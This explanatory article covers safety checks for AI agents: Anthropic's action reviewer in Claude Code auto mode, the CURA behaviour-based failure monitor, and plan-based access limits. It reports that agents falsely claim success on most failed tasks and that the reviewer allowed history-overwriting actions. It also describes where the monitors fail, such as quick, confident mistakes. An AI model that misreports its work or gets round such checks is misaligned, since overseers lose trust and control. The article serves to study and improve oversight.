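In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

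Later changes may have improved these figures. After the company Apollo Research attacked the check with artificial examples, Anthropic strengthened it, and the check's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks differ from the actions in the March tests, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user can also lift some blocks in conversation, but has to name what specifically makes the action dangerous. In Anthropic's example, "you can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. This protects users from agreeing to more than they meant, but a layperson may not know what to name. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though answering such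 questions is one of the things non-experts do best.

This check reviews the agent's actions but not whether they follow the plan, so if the agent skips confirming the copied photos, the check has no action to review. It may still block the deletion that follows, because by default it blocks actions that permanently destroy files that existed before the session.

### Alarms based on behaviour

An agent that fails at a task often reports that it finished. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 361 desktop tasks, and it failed to fully complete 71 of them. It claimed success in 64 of those runs. Of the other seven, six ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one, so the agent never reported that it had failed.

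CURA is a monitor that watches an agent's run for signs of trouble. It tracks how much the agent writes, how long its steps take, whether the screen changes as expected, and whether the agent keeps returning to the same screens. It also searches the agent's reasoning for phrases such as "going in circles", but it doesn't rely on the agent's final claim.

CURA combines these signs into a score $S_t$ for each step and adds up the evidence:

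$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

The total $W_t$ starts at zero. A suspicious step raises it, and a calm step lowers it, but never below zero. At one setting, the alarm sounds when the total reaches 16.97. If every step scores 1.5, each step adds 1 to the total, and the alarm sounds at step 17.

At this setting, CURA caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end of the run, and raised a false alarm in 6.6% of the successful runs. That is about 30 real alarms and 19 false ones. When Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks with a more sensitive setting, the alarm triggered the use of a stronger model on 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. Some of those 23 would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

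The monitor works best when the agent struggles for a long time. It caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several programs, but only 22% on browser tasks and none on document or media-player tasks, where the agent usually made a quick mistake and confidently declared success. Deleting the wrong folder takes one step, so an alarm that needs evidence to build up would probably come too late. The experiment also counted unfinished tasks rather than harm, and an agent can do damage while finishing a task.

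### A bad plan, carried out faithfully

Enforcement can make an agent keep to a plan, but it can't correct mistakes in the plan. In one document-editing task examined by Kumar and colleagues, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about the required style. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. With the right content, the same agent scored 0.99. The two runs couldn't be told apart by the agent's behaviour, so CURA couldn't have caught the error. In tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 97 tasks failed under both security systems because the plan didn't do what the user had asked.

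For the photo job, software could ensure that the agent deletes only the listed photos, only once, and only after confirming the copies. But if the folder syncs with the online account, the user could still lose both sets even though every action matched the plan.

Limits based on a plan can also make unnecessary access look necessary. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) compares two plans for writing a report. One uses approved records on the user's computer, while the other collects more data and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan does need permission to send the data out, so checking only whether the plan needs each permission would reveal no problem. A user who sees only that plan can't tell that the report could be written without sharing the data.
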